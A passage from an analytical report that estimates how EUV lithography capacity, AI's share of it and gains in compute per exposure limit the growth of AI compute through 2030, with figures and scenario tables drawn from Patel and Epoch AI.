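Today's DRAM has its memory cells side by side on the wafer. Memory makers hope to stack them in many layers, as manufacturers already do with flash storage, so that each EUV exposure could help form many more cells. Patel expects this 3D DRAM to still need EUV because the patterns must line up very accurately, but to need far fewer exposures per gigabyte.

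The benefit depends on how many exposures ordinary DRAM needs by then. The table assumes that 3D DRAM would double the memory made with each exposure, but Patel says only that that amount would rise drastically.

| EUV exposures per ordinary DRAM wafer | Tools per gigawatt with ordinary DRAM | Tools per gigawatt with 3D DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

If ordinary DRAM reaches 10 exposures per wafer, a doubling would only bring the requirement back to its present level. Even if memory needed no EUV, the logic chips would still need about 2 tools per gigawatt.

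Patel thinks 3D DRAM will very likely arrive at the end of this decade or early in the next. Manufacturers plan to introduce a smaller version of today's flat memory cell first. To make 3D DRAM, they would then have to refit their fabs with many more etching and deposition machines, which would take time and interrupt production. 3D DRAM is therefore more likely to loosen the EUV limit in the 2030s than before 2030.

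### China's production without EUV

Chinese chipmakers already make 7 nm chips without EUV, using DUV multi-patterning, because export restrictions prevent ASML from selling them EUV tools. Patel says all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm production still depends on ASML's DUV tools. China will account for about 20% of ASML's sales in 2026, and Sterling and Vifflin report strong demand from Chinese companies that make logic chips, including AI and smartphone chips. American lawmakers have proposed further restrictions that could reduce these sales.

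China is also trying to make its own lithography tools. Patel expects it to have fully domestic DUV tools by 2030 and perhaps to make about 100 a year, compared with the 279 ASML sold in 2025, though he calls any estimate "a shot in the dark". He also expects China to have working EUV tools by 2030, but not to make many of them. After ASML's early EUV tools worked, it took five to seven years before chipmakers could use them in mass production.

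China's 7 nm output adds AI chips without using any of ASML's EUV tools, and it is the clearest example of what a country can do with older nodes. Most of these chips are for Chinese customers, so they do little to ease the shortage at TSMC.

Huawei has to choose between phones and AI within one company. It designs Kirin processors for its phones and Ascend accelerators for data centres, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes both with DUV tools. When the two share a production line, using more wafers for Ascend leaves fewer for Kirin. Huawei does not publish how it divides the wafers.

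Poor yields increase the number of phone chips each accelerator displaces, because defects hurt large dies most. If a 7 nm line had 0.2 defects per square centimetre, more than four times the rate assumed earlier for TSMC, a wafer would yield about 530 working phone processors the size of an A19 Pro. The same wafer could instead yield only seven working accelerators with two 800 mm² dies each. Each accelerator would then displace about 76 phone processors, compared with 26 at the lower defect rate. If Huawei improved its yields, it could make many more accelerators without making fewer phones.

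## Projecting how long AI compute can keep growing

AI computing power can probably keep growing at about its recent rate through 2027, and perhaps through 2028 if AI takes nearly all EUV capacity. After that, yearly growth will likely fall below twofold, because more tools and better chips together can't replace the growth that came from AI's rising share of EUV capacity.

### Three factors that multiply

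The projection rests on an equation that is true by definition:

AI compute made in a year = total EUV exposures × AI's share of them × compute per exposure

The growth factors multiply. If fabs make 40% more exposures, AI's share of them rises from 30% to 45%, and each exposure produces 25% more computing power, AI compute grows about 2.6-fold (1.4 × 1.5 × 1.25). Fabs can keep adding exposures and designers can keep improving chips, but AI's share can't rise above 100%.

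If total N3 output stayed constant, raising AI's share from 60% to 86%, as forecast for 2027, would multiply AI chip output on N3 by 1.43. Taking the remaining 14% would multiply it by a further 1.16, for a total factor of 1.67. That is about half a year of growth if AI compute triples every year.

AI's share of all EUV capacity is lower, which leaves more room. There are three rough ways to estimate it:

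- **From wafers.** TSMC's AI chips use a fifth to a quarter of the world's EUV capacity, and HBM takes 22% to 28% of DRAM wafer area. If DRAM fabs make 40% of all exposures, HBM adds 9 to 11 percentage points. Ordinary memory in AI servers might add another 5, for a total of 34% to 41%.
- **From power.** Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, which suggests about 28 gigawatts worldwide. At Patel's exposures per gigawatt, this is 31% of EUV capacity.
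- **From spending.** Total AI investment will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At $50 billion per gigawatt, that pays for 20 gigawatts, or 22% of EUV capacity.

If AI accelerators use 30% of EUV capacity, a reasonable middle value, then taking all of it would multiply AI chip output by 3.3. That is about 16 months of growth at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year.

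AI's share can also rise without anyone else losing capacity. If all the exposures from new tools go to AI chips, phone companies can still make as many chips as before, even though their share falls.

### How fast AI compute has grown

The growth rate depends on what one counts. The table shows several estimates from Epoch AI.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
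| Newly installed computing power | 2.7-fold | 2025 compared with 2024 |
| Total AI computing power | About 3-fold | 2025 |
| OpenAI's computing power | About 4-fold | 2023 to 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 2023 to 2026 |
| Compute for training frontier language models | About 5-fold | Since 2020 |

The first rate is the best benchmark for EUV capacity because it measures yearly production. The others grew faster partly for reasons that have little to do with fab output. Total computing power was still catching up after the surge of 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic were taking a growing share of the world's AI chips.

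The training figure may no longer describe the leading developers. Epoch AI gives a range of four- to sixfold growth a year and puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations (under a fifth of Grok 4's total).

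### Gains in compute per wafer

Chipmakers and designers have also been getting more computing power from each wafer. The next table compares four generations of Nvidia chips, with speeds in trillions of 16-bit operations a second. Patel gives the speeds of the A100, Blackwell and Rubin, and Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, gives the speed of the H100.

| Chip | Year | Node | Dies | Speed | Speed per die | EUV exposures per wafer |
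|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | N7 | 1 | 312 | 312 | Little or no EUV |
| H100 | 2022 | N5 family | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | N5 family | 2 | 1,000–2,000 | 500–1,000 | 14 |
| Rubin | 2026 | N3 | 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 20 |

All these dies are close to the largest size a tool can print, so speed per die is a fair substitute for speed per wafer if yields are similar. Speed per die rose eightfold in the six years from the A100 to Rubin, or about 41% a year. From the H100 to Rubin it rose 2.5-fold in four years, or 26% a year. Blackwell did not raise speed per die, because Nvidia stayed on the same family of nodes and made the chip faster by using twice as much silicon.

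Compute per EUV exposure has grown more slowly because N3 needs more exposures than N5. It rose by 75% between the H100 and Rubin, or 15% a year. These figures cover only the GPU dies. N2 needs about as many EUV layers as N3, so the loss from extra layers should be smaller, but DRAM will need more EUV exposures over the same period.

Lower-precision arithmetic makes the gains look much larger. Halving the number of bits in each number lets a chip do about twice as many operations a second. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Patel says Nvidia designed the A100 mainly for 16-bit numbers, Hopper for 8-bit, and Rubin for 4-bit and 6-bit. If every halving doubles the speed, the gain per die from the A100 at 16 bits to Rubin at 4 bits is 32-fold, or 78% a year, instead of eightfold.

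Part of this extra gain is useful, since many models work well at lower precision. But designers can't repeat it for long, because only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1. Epoch AI also found that new formats took three to four years to become widely adopted in past cycles.

The 2.5-fold growth rate includes little of this effect. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents, and in its sales data it counts 147,645 A100s from early 2022 as 46,554 H100s, or 0.32 each, which is almost the same as the ratio of the two chips' 16-bit performance.

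Counting operations can also understate progress. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips, which have improved faster than arithmetic.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* splits growth in a similar way. It projects that total AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, with 1.35-fold coming from more efficient chips and 1.65-fold from making more of them. The total roughly tripled in 2025, which is faster than the projected rate.

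The projection below assumes that compute per exposure grows 25% a year. This rate is between the 15% for logic exposures and AI 2027's 35%, and close to the gain per wafer from the H100 to Rubin.

With this assumption, past growth in AI compute is the product of growth in exposures, better chips, and growth in AI's share of exposures. ASML's data imply about 52 million exposures in 2022, and fabs can make about 182 million in 2026 at Patel's speed, so exposures have grown by about 37% a year. More exposures and better chips would have multiplied AI compute by only 1.37 × 1.25, or 1.7, each year. For AI compute to have grown 2.5 times a year, AI's share must have grown by about 46% a year, from roughly 14% in 2024 to 30% in 2026.

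AI's rising share of capacity seems to have supplied about 40% of its growth, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. This estimate is the growth that the other two factors leave unexplained, so any error in them changes it. AI took most of the growth in output, so its rising share does not mean that phones lost that much capacity.

### Three cases to 2030

The number of new tools each year follows ASML's July plan and then stays at 110. The average tool speeds up by 10% a year, from 75 wafers an hour in 2026 to 110 in 2030, and runs 90% of the time.

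| Year | Average number of tools | Wafers an hour | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 308 | 75 | 182 million |
| 2027 | 383 | 83 | 249 million |
| 2028 | 480 | 91 | 343 million |
| 2029 | 590 | 100 | 464 million |
| 2030 | 700 | 110 | 606 million |

Total exposures grow 3.3-fold in four years. If AI's share stayed at 30%, AI compute would grow 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year and reach about eight times its 2026 level in 2030.

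The three cases assume that AI's share grows. The 2026 shares are 30% for AI, 20% for phones and 50% for everything else. The phone figure is a rough estimate that includes N5 processors and memory as well as the processors on N2 and N3.

In the first case, phones keep their present capacity of about 36 million exposures a year. PCs, ordinary servers and other uses also keep theirs, so AI gets all the growth. In the second, phones lose half their capacity in 2027 and never recover it. In the third, AI's share of capacity rises to 60% in 2027 and 95% from 2028. The table shows how much AI compute production grows each year.

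| Year | Recent trend | Phones keep their capacity | Phones lose half | AI takes nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.5-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 2028 | 2.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 2029 | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 2030 | 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 2030 compared with 2026 | 39-fold | 21-fold | 22-fold | 26-fold |

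Growth falls below the trend in 2028 in the first two cases and in 2029 in the third. The sooner AI chips take up the capacity, the more sharply growth slows afterwards. In the third case, AI's share of capacity can't rise any further after 2028, so AI compute can then grow only through more exposures and better chips.

Giving AI half of the phones' capacity raises its 2030 output by only 4%, or about two weeks of growth at the recent rate. Giving it nearly all the capacity from every other use adds about 20%, or less than three months of growth. The total number of exposures more than triples between 2026 and 2030, so the capacity that phones have now is a small part of the 2030 total. Who gets the new tools matters much more. If AI gets only its present share of them, its 2030 output is eight times the 2026 level, compared with 21 times if it gets all of them.

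In the first case, AI gets all the growth in EUV capacity, so phone companies would get no additional EUV time for four years. If each DRAM wafer needs ten exposures instead of five, they could make only half as much memory from wafers of the same density.

The growth shown for 2027 is probably too high in all three cases. Fab owners are short of cleanroom space, and a tool that prints memory can't simply start printing processors, so some of that year's growth may come in 2028. Data centre construction could also delay the use of new chips. A data centre that draws more than a gigawatt usually takes several years to build, and Meta's Hyperion will take four to five, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

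AI's starting share of EUV capacity affects how much its output grows more than when that output falls below the trend. In the first case, if AI had 22% of capacity in 2026, its output would grow 28-fold by 2030 and fall below the trend in 2028. If it had 40%, output would grow 17-fold and fall just below the trend in 2027.

If ASML increased its output by 30% a year after 2028, AI compute in the first case would grow 24-fold by 2030 instead of 21-fold, including about 1.9-fold growth in the final year.

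Better chips could make more difference. The next table changes the yearly gain in compute per exposure and shows 2030 output compared with 2026.

| Yearly gain in compute per exposure | Phones keep their capacity | AI takes nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15-fold | 18-fold |
| 25% | 21-fold | 26-fold |
| 40% | 34-fold | 40-fold |

If compute per exposure rises 40% a year, AI could match the trend's 39-fold increase by taking nearly all EUV capacity. Even then, growth in AI compute production would fall below twofold in 2029. To keep production growing 2.5-fold in 2030 without taking capacity from phones, designers would need to raise compute per exposure by 76% that year.

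### A gigawatt a week

Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week, or 52 gigawatts a year, looks feasible if most of the new EUV capacity can go to AI. The table shows potential fab output in 2030, in gigawatts of Rubin-type systems. The lower figures assume ten EUV exposures per DRAM wafer, and the higher ones assume five.

| Case | Gigawatts in 2030 | Altman's 52 gigawatts as a share |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share stays at 30% | 63–90 | 58–83% |
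| Phones keep their capacity | 166–236 | 22–31% |
| Phones lose half | 172–245 | 21–30% |
| AI takes nearly everything | 200–284 | 18–26% |

Patel thinks a quarter of the world's output is reasonable for OpenAI, because he expected the company to have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell GPUs deployed in 2026. Meeting Altman's goal would take a similar share in the three cases. But if AI's share of EUV stayed at 30%, OpenAI would need well over half of all AI chips.

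To meet the goal, OpenAI would have to add about 40 times as much capacity each year as it did in 2025, when it grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, this would cost $2.6 trillion a year.

Money could limit AI compute before EUV capacity does, because companies may not be able to pay for everything fabs could produce in the three cases. Making 166 to 236 gigawatts of systems and building data centres for them would cost $8 trillion to $12 trillion a year at Patel's price. That is roughly a tenth of the world's present yearly economic output, based on Epoch AI's estimate that $1 trillion is almost 1% of it.

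Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion for the leading developers. Once they use most of the world's AI compute, keeping their compute growing fourfold a year would require investment to more than double annually, even with better chips. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### How Epoch AI's 2024 forecast has fared

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that GPU production would grow by 30% to 100% a year through 2030. Its median estimate was that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run in 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

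If AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year and compute per wafer grows by about 25%, the number of AI wafers must double each year. Growth in chip production so far has therefore been close to 100%, the upper limit of Epoch AI's forecast.

The 100 million estimate also looks reasonable. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and sales at the trend rate would bring the total to about 53 million by the end of 2026. If AI's share of EUV then stayed at 30%, the total would reach about 640 million by the end of 2030. A developer with a fifth of that total that used 80% of its share for training would have about 100 million for training. If phones kept their capacity but AI got all the growth, the same developer would have about 230 million.

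The forecast was less accurate about where the capacity would come from. Epoch AI expected data-centre GPUs to take around 20% of leading-edge wafers and the supply of those wafers to grow by 5% to 20% a year. AI chips now take an estimated 37% to 51% of TSMC's EUV exposures. Wafer output also seems to have grown faster than forecast. Epoch AI estimated TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity at 2.2 million wafers a year in early 2024, and TSMC's third-quarter 2026 revenue implies about 5.3 million a year, including N2. That is growth of about 40% a year, although Epoch AI's range for the 2024 figure was wide enough to allow much slower growth.

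Epoch AI expected packaging and HBM to limit chip production, and wafer supply to be sufficient. This was right at first. In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI. A year later, N3 wafers had become the tighter limit.

The 2024 forecast mentioned that AI could come to dominate the leading nodes, but left this possibility out of its main projection. Apple had taken about 90% of N3 in 2023, and the forecast noted that Nvidia might be able to outbid it. The forecast also calculated an upper limit in which TSMC used all its capacity at 5 nm and below for GPUs, which raised the possible computing power about tenfold. Switching all of that capacity to GPUs would add less now, because AI already has a much larger share of it.

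Developers have been slower to use their chips for giant training runs. The forecast was that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times as large as Grok 4's training run. If Anthropic's recent models are typical, developers may not want to train models that large even when they have the chips.

### What slower hardware growth would mean for AI progress

If production growth falls to 1.8-fold a year, AI developers will still have much more compute every year. Growth in the total compute in use also slows later than growth in production. In the case where phones keep their capacity, production grows 1.8-fold in 2030, but the total grows about 1.9-fold if companies keep old chips running.

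They have good reason to do so. Patel said in March 2026 that some AI companies were paying up to $2.40 an hour for H100s on two- to three-year contracts, well above the $1.40 an hour it costs to provide one. Newer models also make these old chips more useful. According to Patel, an H100 can produce more and better text with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4. A shortage of new chips would make old ones even more valuable.

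Epoch AI does not expect AI progress to stop if compute growth slows. Chips will continue to improve, and developers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

The leading developers can also increase their compute faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In an Epoch AI example, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

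Like AI's share of EUV capacity, this share has a ceiling, and the two companies would reach it sooner if chip production grew more slowly. If the world's total compute grew only 1.8-fold a year, they could keep quadrupling theirs for about two years before they had all of the world's compute. Their growth would then have to slow to the industry's rate.

A developer can also move compute between serving users and research. If it uses 60% for users and 40% for research and training, moving 20 percentage points to research would raise its research compute by half but leave a third less for customers, whose payments fund the next chips. Patel estimated in March that Anthropic would need about four more gigawatts to add $60 billion in revenue over ten months, even without expanding its research compute. He estimated that the company had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts in total at the time.

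Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* expects a compute shortage to make access to the best models more expensive and push everyday users to smaller ones. It adds that this need not make their AI worse than it is now, because efficiency is improving so quickly that small models should soon match today's best.

Slower hardware growth might have only a modest effect, mainly because algorithms are improving too. Better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer. McCandlish's figures support this, since Anthropic advanced the frontier with training runs much smaller than Grok 4's. He also expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs grow little.

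But developers need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to test new ideas by training models, and many of the ideas fail. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for work other than serving users and final training runs, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes compute as essential for the experiments that lead to progress. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

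Small training runs are weak evidence that AI progress needs little compute, because they leave out the compute used for the experiments behind them. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Much of this probably went to serving customers, but some paid for the experiments behind its more efficient models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent monitoring group found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's compute also grew quickly over that period, so the speed-up does not show what would happen if compute growth slowed.

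Suppose that every year hardware grows 2.5-fold and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year and doubles about every four months. If hardware growth falls to 1.8-fold and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute doubles about every five months. If slower hardware growth also cuts the yearly gain from algorithms to twofold, it doubles every six and a half months.

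Researchers don't know which of these is closer to the truth, because compute and algorithms have improved together. AI systems that do research still need chips, both to run on and for their experiments. But if they can get more out of each experiment than people do, progress could speed up even as chip production slows.
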